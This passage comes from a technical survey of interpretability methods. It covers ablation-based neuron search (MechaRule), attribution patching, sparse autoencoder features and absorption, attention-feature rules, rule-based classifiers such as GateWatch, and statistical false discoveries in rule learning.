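Each of the best rules divides the prompts into those that match it and those that don't. MechaRule searches separately for neurons whose ablation breaks right answers and neurons whose ablation repairs wrong ones.

### Flip rate, strength and selectivity

The flip rate of a set of neurons $A$ is the share of prompts whose outcome changes when $A$ is ablated. MechaRule calculates it separately for prompts that match the rule, $\delta_+(A)$, and prompts that don't, $\delta_-(A)$. Two more measures follow from these:

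$$\text{strength} = \max\{\delta_+(A),\ \delta_-(A)\} \qquad \text{selectivity} = \delta_+(A) - \delta_-(A)$$

Intervening on a neuron in layer 26 of Qwen2-7B, for example, broke 74% of the right answers on prompts that matched the rule and 57% on the others, so the neuron's strength is 0.74 and its selectivity is 0.17. For a neuron in layer 4, the figures were 97% and 100%, which give a strength of 1.00 and a selectivity of −0.03. The model's arithmetic depends heavily on the layer-4 neuron, but to nearly the same degree whether or not the prompt matches the rule.

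Sovrano and colleagues call a neuron an agonist if its strength is at least 0.2. The search selects neurons by strength alone and records selectivity only for later analysis, so it can return neurons unrelated to the rule that started it.

### A shortlist from gradients

Gradients are much cheaper to compute than ablations. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, examine attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing a neuron's activation as

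$$(\text{replacement value} - \text{current activation}) \times \text{gradient}$$

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every neuron at once.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the neuron's activation. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the activation is 3, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect is 0, even though replacing the activation with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Kramár and colleagues found misses of this kind in practice. They also found cases where a neuron's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either effect makes the total estimate far too low. Ablating the shortlisted neurons will show which ones were included wrongly, but it won't find neurons missing from the shortlist.

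MechaRule uses a refined version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient along the path between two values and multiplies it by the difference between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

In some runs the shortlist excluded few neurons, if any. Sovrano and colleagues report that it kept 43,008 neurons in Qwen2-1.5B, which is every neuron of this kind in the model (28 layers with 1,536 each). When they limited the list to 25,000 neurons, the number for which MechaRule found a rule dropped from 37 to 24. A shorter list would save computation, but it seems to lose neurons that matter.

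### Searching in groups

The third step is a version of group testing. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces the method to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper way to screen American recruits for syphilis. If a laboratory mixes blood from many recruits and the mixture tests negative, one test clears them all. If it tests positive, the laboratory can divide the group and test again.

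With $k$ positive cases among $n$ people, repeated halving takes about $k \log_2(n/k)$ tests, plus a small multiple of $k$. A layer of Qwen2-7B has 3,584 of the neurons that MechaRule examines. If 10 of them were agonists, group testing would need roughly 85 tests plus a few tens more, compared with 3,584 for testing each neuron. The advantage disappears when positive cases are common. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that once about 37% of the items are positive, no method guaranteed to find every positive case can use fewer tests than individual testing.

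MechaRule ablates a group of neurons together and measures the group's strength on up to 64 matching and 64 non-matching prompts. Because such small samples are noisy, it calculates an upper confidence limit and drops the group only if this limit is below 0.2. With 64 prompts of each kind, this allows at most 6 flips in either set. If it keeps the group, it splits it in two and tests both halves. It applies the same lenient test to single neurons, so it keeps a neuron that flips 7 of 64 prompts (11%), even though the neuron's measured strength is well below 0.2.

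One search in Qwen2-7B shows why few ablations are needed when one neuron dominates. Ablating a group of 475 neurons in layer 4 broke at least 99% of right answers. Ablating one half of that group broke no more than 19%, while ablating the other half still broke at least 99%. Eight more splits led to the layer-4 neuron described above, which broke 97% to 100% when ablated by itself. Its effect was large enough to be obvious in every group that contained it. Sovrano and colleagues call this pattern overtopping.

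Strong neurons also tend to flip the answers to the same prompts. In layer 26, one neuron broke 46% of right answers on non-matching prompts and another broke 57%, but a group of 860 neurons that included both broke only 61%. Adding the two effects would give 103%. This is a problem for group methods that assume effects add up. Kramár and colleagues tested several of these methods and found that gradient attribution identified the important neurons with less computation. MechaRule assumes only that a group containing a strong neuron is also strong.

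### When a group hides a neuron

A group can be weak even though it contains a strong neuron. Suppose ablating neuron 7 repairs 30% of the model's wrong answers. If the group also contains a neuron like the one in layer 4, ablating the whole group leaves the model with almost no right answers. The group's repair rate is then close to 0, so the search drops the whole group, including neuron 7. Blood testing has a milder version of this problem, because healthy blood can dilute an infected sample until the test misses it.

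Sovrano and colleagues prove that their search reaches every agonist, assuming that every group containing an agonist has a strength of at least 0.2. The proof also requires confidence limits that allow for the number of groups tested. They used less strict limits in the experiments because the strict ones were too wide to rule out many groups.

To measure how much the search misses, they also ablated every shortlisted neuron individually for one starting rule in each combination of task, model and direction. The table gives the search's recall against this exhaustive test for both main tasks. The totals for each direction are sums of the paper's separate results.

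| Strength of the neuron | Breaking a success | Reversing a failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 436 of 632 (69%) | 11 of 159 (7%) | 447 of 791 (57%) |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 209 of 219 (95%) | 6 of 55 (11%) | 215 of 274 (78%) |
| 0.5 to 1 | 121 of 121 (100%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 129 of 133 (97%) |
| All | 766 of 972 (79%) | 25 of 226 (11%) | 791 of 1,198 (66%) |

The 97% in the paper's abstract is accurate but covers only the strongest ninth of the neurons. The search works very well for breaking successes, and nearly all its misses are in the weakest tier. Some of those are borderline cases, because with 64 prompts a measured strength of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.05, so another sample could move many of these neurons across the threshold.

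The search misses nearly nine in ten cases when the goal is to reverse a failure. Hidden neurons like the one in the example are probably a large part of the reason. Ablating hundreds of neurons at once is also likely to damage something the model needs, which is enough to break an answer but prevents a repair.

On average, the search took 2.14% as many ablations as the exhaustive test, ranging from 0.04% to 10.27%. The searches that used the fewest ablations were not the most successful. In Qwen2-1.5B, the search for neurons that repair arithmetic errors used only 0.42% as many ablations, but it found 3 of 23 neurons. It used so few because it dropped large groups early, including those that contained the other 20.

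### A rule for each neuron

Once MechaRule has found a neuron, it uses RuleSHAP again to learn an input-to-flip rule. One such rule might be "if the result is between 175 and 200, ablating this neuron turns a right answer into a wrong one".

For arithmetic, MechaRule found 135 agonists in Qwen2-7B, 40 in Qwen2-1.5B and 310 in GPT-J. A strong neuron doesn't always have a good rule. Of the 1,749 agonists across both tasks, 399 had rules with an MCC of at least 0.70 on held-out examples. The layer-4 neuron, for example, breaks nearly every answer, so there is hardly any difference between prompts for a rule to describe. In other cases, the predicates may not include the property that matters.

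The rule from the first step helps, but the search still finds many neurons without it. When Sovrano and colleagues instead grouped prompts by the similarity of the model's internal states, the search found 1,211 neurons with rules over both tasks, compared with 1,486 when a learned rule divided the prompts and 242 when the rule was deliberately meaningless. Dividing the prompts sensibly seems to matter a lot, but the division need not come from a rule that people can read.

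### Breaking answers and repairing them

In all three models, for every arithmetic question answered correctly, ablating at least one of the identified neurons made the answer wrong. Ablation also corrected 72.8% of wrong answers in Qwen2-7B, 48.6% in Qwen2-1.5B and 11.7% in GPT-J.

Qwen2-7B's 72.8% repair rate counts an error as repaired if any one of 135 separate ablations corrects it. No single ablation corrects that many errors, so anyone using them to repair answers would have to know which one to apply to each prompt. Some repairs may also be luck. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that better models make more near misses, and an answer that is off by one digit might become right after many different disturbances. The 100% figure for broken answers is unsurprising for Qwen2-7B, since the layer-4 neuron alone breaks almost all of them. For GPT-J, that figure covers only the 2% of prompts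 that the model answered correctly before ablation.

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient or whether a better activation would help. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether better activations help in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations in symbols, Python code and word problems, and looked for cases that it got right in one form but wrong in another. They then copied the activations of selected neurons from the successful run into the failed one.

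Naganna and colleagues shortlisted 2,000 neurons per layer by gradient, ranked them by activation patching, and selected ones that mattered in all three forms. Copying about 50 of these neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in shared neurons rather than from a separate mechanism for each form. The evidence is weaker than the repair rates suggest. They copied activations from layer 16 onwards, and by layer 19 a simple classifier could usually recover the answer from the model's internal state, so the copied activations may already have contained the answer. If so, the repairs show that these neurons carry the answer, but not why the failed run went wrong.

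Their results also suggest caution about attaching one rule to a neuron. When they classified the shared neurons with the method from the bag-of-heuristics study, only 31% got exactly the same labels in all three forms, although most labels overlapped. A rule learned from problems written as "226 − 68 =" may need changes before it fits the same neuron on word problems.

### Early layers or late layers?

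In Qwen2-7B, attribution and ablation point to very different layers for arithmetic. Of the 50 neurons that EAP-IG ranked highest, 37 were in layer 27, near the output, and none were in layers 3 or 4. Of the 50 neurons with the strongest ablation effects, 42 were in layers 3 and 4, and only 4 were in layers 26 and 27.

Sovrano and colleagues explain that the two methods disagree because they measure different things. Attribution favours neurons close to the output, which directly change the scores of possible answers. Ablation also identifies early neurons that later layers depend on, even if those neurons contribute little to the choice between 158 and 159. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on a short list from gradients, because the top 50 would have missed most of the neurons with the largest effects.

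It's less clear that the early neurons do anything specific to arithmetic. A change in layer 4 passes through every later layer, so an unusual value there might disrupt the model in general. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations can have such side effects. But only 9 of the 135 arithmetic neurons were also among the 120 they found in the same model for their other main task, and a neuron whose replacement disrupted the model in general would probably be in both sets. A more direct check would be to ablate the early neurons and see whether the model can still write ordinary sentences.

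The results also don't contradict the bag-of-heuristics study as directly as they might seem to. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons only in the later layers, so they couldn't have found strong ones in layers 3 and 4. The units also differ, because their neurons are values inside a multilayer perceptron, whereas MechaRule's are positions in the perceptron's output, to which thousands of inner neurons contribute.

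### Changing the replacement value

Sovrano and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment on Qwen2-7B with a different replacement value. For each neuron, they used the value closest to its overall average among those it had taken on some input, instead of its average at the same position. The number of neurons with rules fell from 135 to 50, but ablating these neurons one at a time was still enough to break every right answer.

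A drop this large is surprising, because the observed value closest to an average is usually very near that average. But the comparison also changes which average is used. The original average is specific to a position, while the new value is the observed one closest to an average over all positions. That change may matter more than whether the value really occurred. Testing the overall average as well would separate the two explanations.

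Whatever the reason, the number of neurons that MechaRule finds, like a Shapley score from ablation, depends heavily on the replacement value.

### A check on language inference

Sovrano and colleagues also tried MechaRule on HANS, a set of language-inference problems that test whether models rely on shallow cues. A model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", although nearly all the words are the same.

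On 1,024 problems, Qwen2-7B gave the correct label 61.5% of the time, Qwen2-1.5B 32.3% and GPT-J never. MechaRule found 29 neurons with rules in Qwen2-7B and 26 in Qwen2-1.5B. In both models, nearly every right answer became wrong under at least one of the separate ablations. The ablations also repaired 48.2% of the wrong answers in Qwen2-7B and 19.8% in Qwen2-1.5B. As in arithmetic, repairs were rarer than breakages, and more common in the more accurate model.

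In the arithmetic runs, MechaRule ablates neurons only while the model generates its answer, after it has processed the prompt normally. This found no reliable agonists on HANS, probably because the model has mostly determined how the two sentences are related before it starts to answer. Sovrano and colleagues therefore ablated neurons during the prompt as well, which worked. Ablating them only during the answer would have wrongly suggested that no single neuron mattered much.

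## Are sparse autoencoder features better material for rules than neurons?

Most of the strong neurons that MechaRule found had no good rule. One likely reason is polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this to superposition, in which a model represents each concept with a combination of neurons. This lets the model represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but it also means that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

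Rules over such neurons grow quickly, as with the VisionLogic predicate that was true for both foxes' ears and the tops of churches.

Researchers use SAEs in the hope of giving each concept a unit of its own. In symbols, an SAE rewrites the activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + e$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction in the dictionary, and $e$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. A common version trains the SAE to minimise $\|e\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)$, where no activation can be negative. The second term makes every active feature cost something, so most features are zero on any one input. Another version, the Top-K SAE, drops this penalty and keeps only the $K$ highest activations.

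If the hope comes true, a rule about foxes needs one test instead of many.

### What a test on a feature can express

Rules over features can also be shorter than rules over neurons. When a network's output depends on the sum of two neurons' activations, rules that test one neuron at a time need many tests to approximate the diagonal boundary. An SAE computes each feature from a weighted sum of all the neurons, so a single test on the right feature can match that boundary exactly.

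*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses which concepts an AND of SAE features can pick out. In an SAE that sets negative values to zero, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so an AND of several features fires inside a convex region, which is a shape without dents. For a finite set of examples, some AND can pick out a concept exactly if and only if no other example lies inside the smallest convex shape around the concept's examples. If a concept forms two clusters with examples of something else between them, no AND can pick it out exactly, and the rule needs an OR.

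The theorem concerns features that could exist, but training may not find them. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on numerical representations of photographs and looked for the features that best matched each class. For tench, a kind of fish, the best single feature in one SAE had an F1 score of 0.446, and an AND of five features reached 0.768. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, using three features instead of one raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. These are large classes, and a narrower concept might have a better-matching feature, but a trained SAE doesn't guarantee a feature for each concept a person has in mind.

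### Rules from attention weights

A feature still needs a description. Researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most and guess what those texts have in common. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's weights to derive rules that link inputs to a feature's activation. The features come from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Attention heads copy information from earlier words to the current one.

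At position $t$, a head outputs a weighted average over the positions up to $t$:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp\left(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's state at position $i$, the $W$ matrices are learned weights, and the attention weights $a_{t,i}$ add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on each head's output. Let $u$ be that SAE's encoder vector for one output feature, which fires when $y_t^\top u$ is high enough.

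The next step is to replace each $x_i$ with its sum of input features, which come from a second SAE, and to ignore the error $e$:

$$y_t^\top u = \sum_{i \le t}\sum_k a_{t,i}\, f_k(x_i)\, \underbrace{d_k^\top W_V^\top u}_{\text{value score of } k}$$

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i = \sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, \underbrace{d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k}_{\text{attention score of } q,\,k}$$

Both scores depend only on weights, so computing them doesn't require running the model. The value score measures how much input feature $k$ raises the output feature once the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current position directs attention to an earlier position with feature $k$.

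When both scores are positive, they give a skip-gram rule: if $k$ occurred earlier and $q$ is present now, the output feature fires. One first-layer feature fires on the word "then" in sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then". The rule from its highest-scoring pair, with "If" as $k$ (value score 0.139) and "then" as $q$ (attention score 0.132), explains most of what the feature does.

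The input SAE has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features that direct the most attention to it. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs by weight or by gradient. Weight-based ranking multiplies the pair's two scores. Gradient-based ranking multiplies each pair's attention score by a dummy variable equal to 1 and measures how much the output feature would change on some training texts if that variable changed slightly. They then join the best pairs with OR to form one description.

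Weight-based ranking needs no data, but it does not account for which query-key pairs occur in real text. For example, for the "If ... then" feature, the key with the next-highest value score is "Both", and its strongest query is the word fragment "én".

### Exceptions and counts

The rules for some features need an exception. A feature in the first layer fires on "com" after "://", so it seems to mark the end of web addresses, but it doesn't fire on "http://twitter.com". The attention score between "com" and "twitter" (0.097) is higher than the one between "com" and "://" (0.079), and "twitter" has a value score of −0.007. Friedman and colleagues call "twitter" a distractor and describe the result as an absence rule.

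The value score of "twitter" is only slightly negative, so the suppression must come mainly from the attention it takes away from "://". Suppose the exponents in the attention formula are 2 for "://" and 3 for "twitter", and ignore all other words. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://", and the feature gets 0.119. With "twitter", only 27% of the attention goes to "://", and the total falls to $0.27 \times 0.119 - 0.73 \times 0.007 \approx 0.027$. If the value score of "twitter" were exactly 0, the total would still fall to 0.032.

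People who describe a feature from its top examples will tend to miss such exceptions, because the texts that activate the feature most contain no distractor.

A head can also count how often a word has appeared. For example, one first-layer feature is usually more active when "games" has appeared several times. This can happen when the first position in the text absorbs attention that no other word attracts. If that position attracts as much attention as three mentions of "games", one mention gets 1/4 of the attention, two get 2/5, and three get 1/2. A feature that needs "games" to get at least 0.45 of the attention will fire only from the third mention onwards. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting rules, and their automatic procedure covers only the other two types.

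It is hard to say how common absence rules are. The paper reports them for more than a fourth of first-layer features in its abstract and more than a third in its introduction. The results section reports a distractor for most features, apparently across all layers, and the appendix adds that the share grows in higher layers. These figures could all be true, but the lowest is the safest. Even that figure includes distractors that exist in the weights, whether or not they matter in practice. In real text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the feature was less active on those. Each copy of the distractor word added to the start of a text lowered the activation further. Any extra word takes some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would make this result more convincing.

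### How well the attention rules fit

To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues drew 100 random features from each attention head. For each feature, they took the 100 text prefixes with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes on which it was inactive, and used half for ranking the pairs and half for evaluation. (The appendix describes 150 of each, divided into three sets. Either way, the final test has 50 active and 50 inactive prefixes.)

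Longer lists of pairs had higher recall. Gradient-based ranking reached a given recall with fewer pairs than weight-based ranking, but its precision was lower. Part of the precision gap may arise because a rule that never fires is given a precision of 1, which favours the method whose rules fire less often. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most of the features well. Features in later layers needed more pairs and were still described less well.

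The test is easy on precision, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, because a random inactive prefix seldom resembles an active one. The rule "'://' and then 'com'" would probably score perfectly for the web-address feature, since 50 random prefixes are unlikely to include a Twitter link. (The equal numbers of active and inactive prefixes also make precision look higher than it would be in ordinary text.)

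The rules have other limits. Only first-layer rules can mention words; rules in later layers refer to features that need descriptions of their own. The rules also assume that the feature with a high value score is the one that attracts attention. This is false for a feature that fires when the previous word is an adjective, because position determines the attention and the adjective determines the value. A rule made of 100 pairs joined by OR is also long, even if each pair is easy to read. Friedman and colleagues found rules for many SAE features, but they didn't apply the procedure to neurons, so their results don't show whether neurons would have worse rules.

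### Features that miss part of their concept

The penalty on active features is meant to make them clean, but it also damages them. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with "s" and another for words that start with "st". Representing "stasis" with both features takes two activations. If the direction of the "st" feature includes a little of the "s" direction, the "st" feature alone reproduces the vector nearly as well with only one. Training therefore favours an "s" feature that doesn't activate on words like "stasis", a problem researchers call feature absorption.

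Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the 168,964 vocabulary entries made only of English letters. They counted a word as absorbed if the model's internal state clearly contained the word's first letter, the letter's own features were all inactive, and another feature supplied the letter's direction. The absorption rate reached 22% to 32% in the widest Top-K SAEs when only 20 to 40 features could be active at once. It was at most 2.4% in the Top-K SAEs that allowed 160 or more active features, and at most 7.8% in the SAEs with a penalty.

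In one of the smaller SAEs, feature 3477 is the best match for "starts with s", with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. It misses 682 of the test words, and another feature, 2108, absorbs 306 of these. An accurate description of feature 3477 therefore needs an exception for many words with "st". A rule for "starts with s" could use "3477 or 2108", but only 56% of the words that activate feature 2108 start with "s". Feature 2108 also fires on "RestController" and "estanding".

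Such repairs can get long. In a wider SAE, each letter has about 79 absorbing features on average, and it takes 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed words. Rules over SAE features can therefore need as many exceptions and alternatives as rules over neurons.

Allowing more active features reduces absorption but brings back polysemanticity. The table gives averages over the 26 letters for Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features. The middle column shows the share of a letter's words on which only a narrower feature fires, and the last two columns show scores for the letter's main feature.

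| Active features per word | Only a narrower feature fires | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

With 640 active features, the main feature for one letter fires on at least half of the words for each of about nine letters. No feature in any of the three settings would work as a one-test rule for its letter.

In the usual account of absorption, a specific concept takes over part of a general one that contains it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two features merely overlap, and they report that none of 7,067 absorbing features fires mostly where the general feature fires. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because under the usual account the general feature doesn't fire on words the specific one has taken over, so the two would seldom fire together anyway. Better evidence for overlap is that about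 half of the words that activate an absorbing feature don't start with the letter the general feature detects.

### Putting features into words

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether short written rules can describe features. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 a list of 30 words that activate a feature and 30 that don't, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. The inactive words matched the active ones in length, frequency and whether they were English, so that a rule like "long, rare words" could not succeed by accident. In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and the held-out words, and asked it to pick the words that satisfied the rule.

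In a random sample, the language model produced a rule for 79% of the features, but only 26% passed the held-out test. A rule passed if the share of active words it accepted and the share of inactive words it rejected averaged at least 75%. The failed rules often described only a feature's most typical words.

Even a high score on held-out words can be misleading. For the feature that covers words starting with "b", one rule had an F1 score of 0.93 on the held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The feature also fires on words like "getBean" and "listBox", and it seems to mean roughly "a b near the start". The held-out sample contained a fixed number of words from each group instead of their true proportions, so false alarms lowered the scores of broad rules too little.

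The results on pairs are the most useful for combining features into rules. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that fire together much more often than chance. For 31% of the pairs, a written rule described the overlap, "A and B", with an F1 above 0.7. In one of these pairs, a feature for forms of "add" and one for verbs of sorting together picked out verbs such as "insert" and "delete". For "A and not B", the form that exceptions to a rule usually take, a written rule reached that F1 for only 1% to 4% of the pairs.

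### Features as the conditions of a rule

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, put SAE features in the if-part of a rule and use the rule to classify text. They use the language model Gemma-2-9B and 24 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

Each feature gives three predicates: it fires on the last token, it fires anywhere in the text, or it fires at least twice. With 42 layers and about 16,000 features per layer, there are roughly two million predicates. GateWatch scores each one by how much more often it is true in one class than in the other. This score equals the distance of NeuroLogic's purity score from 1 and, like purity, discards features that are informative only in combination. GateWatch then builds rules from the best predicates with AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two), and chooses among these rules using 100 validation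 examples per task.

Three methods build the rules. The first trains an ordinary classifier, uses chip-design software to convert it into a circuit, and removes parts that hardly affect accuracy. The second searches directly for short formulas. The third trains a network of adjustable logic gates. The direct search did best on average, with rules that used only 3.8 features. The table compares the direct search with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations.

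| Method | What it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on all SAE features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| Rules with at most five gates | 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| Rules with at most five gates | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

When short rules and probes had access to the same layers and tokens, the rules were 7.64 percentage points behind the SAE probe and nearly 10 behind the best raw-activation probe. The headline result, that the rules come within 1.2 points of the full SAE probe, is from a comparison in which only the rules had access to every layer and token.

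The rules' logical form doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Spanioli and David trained four classifiers more flexible than the rules on the features the rules had selected, and these scored between 80.39% and 80.61%, almost exactly the same as the rules. The loss must come earlier, from the SAE or from the choice of so few features.

Results also differed by task. On 13 tasks where the label depends on what a text contains, such as sentiment or spam, the rules beat the full SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points. On 11 tasks about relations, such as whether one sentence follows from another, they trailed it by 5.58 points. This makes sense if features mostly track which topics and words are present, since a relation between two sentences can change while the words stay the same.

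A readable rule can also be hard to understand. One rule decides whether a passage fails to answer a question. It uses five features, and Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes them as technical processes, intellectual property, social activism, crises and punctuation. None of these has an obvious connection with answering questions. Either the descriptions, which a language model wrote, are wrong, or the rule exploits topics that happen to go with one answer in this data set. Spanioli and David acknowledge that some descriptions are vague or mistaken, and they haven't tested whether people understand these rules better than the largest weights of a probe. (Readable descriptions are limited evidence in any case, since Heap and colleagues obtained them from SAEs on networks with random weights.)

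### Comparison with raw activations

Raw activations did better than SAE features in GateWatch, which is consistent with larger comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the source of GateWatch's tasks and probes, found that probes on SAE features did not consistently beat probes on raw activations over 113 data sets, according to Spanioli and David's summary. Feldhus and Kopf's survey also cites results from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than linear probes.

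This was disappointing, because each SAE feature should be closer to a single concept, which was a good reason to expect the opposite. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), for example, tried SAE features as probe inputs for that reason.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) shows that noisy labels in real data sets do not fully explain SAEs' errors. It uses artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes on these activations detected the 4,096 most common features with a mean F1 of 0.974, whereas the best SAE reached about 0.88, so the SAE lost some of the information present in the activations. The first-letter experiments also suggest that SAEs lose information, since a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's internal state identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy.

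These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because a probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an SAE learns its features without labels. If researchers already know which concept they are looking for, they should probably train a probe. An SAE is more useful when they don't, because it can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label.

The comparisons also don't show whether features make better rules than neurons. A probe on raw activations normally gives a weight to each of thousands of neurons, so it is not a short rule. The most direct test, which Spanioli and David don't report, would be to run GateWatch's search on thresholded neurons, with the same limit of five gates, and compare the accuracies.

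### When the target is the model's behaviour

GateWatch's rules predict labels of a text, and a rule that detects spam may not predict what the model does with it. The same search would work with a different target, such as whether the model refuses a request, and would then produce activation-to-output rules. But we can infer little from the accuracies above about how accurate those rules would be.

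*GAVEL*, the proposal for shareable safety rules, does aim at the model's behaviour. It avoids SAEs because they take a lot of computation to train and may not contain a feature for the concept that a safety policy needs. Instead, it trains a classifier to recognise chosen "cognitive elements", such as making a threat or telling someone to click a link. To get training data for threats, it prompts the model to think about making threats while revising a threatening sentence, and records the outputs of the attention layers. People write the rules by hand. The rule against phishing, for example, fires if the model is creating content and also directs someone to click, grant access or reveal personal information.

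This guarantees that every condition in a rule has an intended meaning, though the detector can still be wrong. But someone has to think of each element in advance and collect hundreds of examples of it, so the method cannot reveal a condition that nobody expected.

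## Why does a search that misses fewer real rules also return more false ones?

A search can find an unexpected rule only if it tries many rules that nobody had in mind. Most of these are false, and some of the false ones fit the recorded examples by chance. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) calls such rules false discoveries, meaning patterns that appear in a sample but don't hold in the wider population.

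### Rules that fit by luck

Suppose a table has 50 yes-or-no predicates, and a rule learner considers every AND of three of them. There are 19,600 ways to choose three predicates, and a rule can require each one to be true or false, which makes $19{,}600 \times 2^3 = 156{,}800$ rules.

Suppose also that the outcome is a coin toss, so that no rule is real, and that each rule fires on exactly ten examples. The chance that a given rule is right all ten times is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. On average, about 153 rules will have a precision of 1 by chance. If we then test these 153 on ten new examples each, the expected number that are perfect again is $153/1{,}024 \approx 0.15$.

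Many of the rules share two of their three predicates, so they fire on some of the same examples. This overlap doesn't change the averages, but rules that fit by chance tend to come in groups because of it. Five similar rules that all fit perfectly are therefore not much more convincing than one.

More false rules can fit by luck when one outcome is more common than the other than when the outcome is a coin toss. If the outcome is "yes" 90% of the time, about 54,700 of the rules will be right on all ten firings. Activations add to the problem because each neuron can supply many predicates. In a table of 1,000 examples, up to 999 thresholds on one neuron divide the examples differently, so rules about a neuron have many more chances to fit by luck than rules about a yes-or-no variable.

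Now suppose that 20 of the candidates are real rules. Each is right on 90% of its firings, because real rules about networks are seldom perfect. The rule learner keeps every rule that meets a minimum accuracy, and the table shows the average results for different minimums.

| Required score | Real rules found (of 20) | Spurious rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 7 | 153 |
| 9 of 10 | 15 | 1,684 |
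| 8 of 10 | 19 | 8,575 |
| 32 of 40 | 20 | 14 |

Relaxing the requirement from ten to eight raises the search's recall from about 35% to 93%, but it keeps 56 times as many spurious rules. Changing the threshold on the same data improves one column at the expense of the other, but more data improves both. The last row has the same 80% requirement as the row above, with four times as many firings for each rule.

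### The best of many scores

Researchers usually look at the highest-scoring rules first, and these scores tend to be too high. Suppose 100 rules are each right half of the time, and we measure each one's precision on 100 firings. A single measurement is typically off by about 0.05, but the highest of the 100 will be around 0.63. With 10,000 such rules, the highest will be around 0.69. This happens because of selection bias: each score is a fair estimate by itself, but choosing the highest favours rules that happened to score too high.

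*Overfitting Explained* (1997) attributes overfitting to this mistake. Most modelling algorithms pick the best of several components, then test whether it is good enough to add to the model. The test compares its score with what chance would produce for one component, when it should use what chance would produce for the best of them. If each of 100 independent, useless components has a 5% chance of passing, the best of them passes with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%.

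The same bias affects the probabilities that some methods attach to their rules. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) studies RuleCOSI+, which condenses a collection of decision trees into a short list of rules. RuleCOSI+ gives each rule a probability equal to its precision on the training data. It also uses these precisions to decide which rules to combine and prune, so rules that look good by chance are more likely to survive.

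A standard remedy is to smooth the estimates. A rule that fires five times and is right each time has a precision of 1, but the Laplace correction adds one imaginary example of each class and gives 6/7, or about 0.86. RCProb, Obregon's replacement for RuleCOSI+, uses more elaborate smoothing during the search. For the final rules, it relies more on the original trees' probabilities when a rule fires on few examples.

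On 23 data sets, RCProb reduced log-loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, by a median of 71.9% for random forests and 62.5% for boosted trees. It also returned nearly 40% fewer rules, and Obregon detected no difference in classification performance. So at least some of the extra rules seem to have been unnecessary. But smoothing by itself doesn't correct for the number of rules the search tried. The Laplace correction gives each of the 153 lucky rules above a probability of 11/12, or about 0.92, when the true probability is 0.5.

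### Adding clauses with OR

Joining clauses with OR makes it even easier to fit noise. A new clause can make a rule fire on more examples but never on fewer, so the rule's recall on the training data cannot fall. Each new clause may also add false firings.

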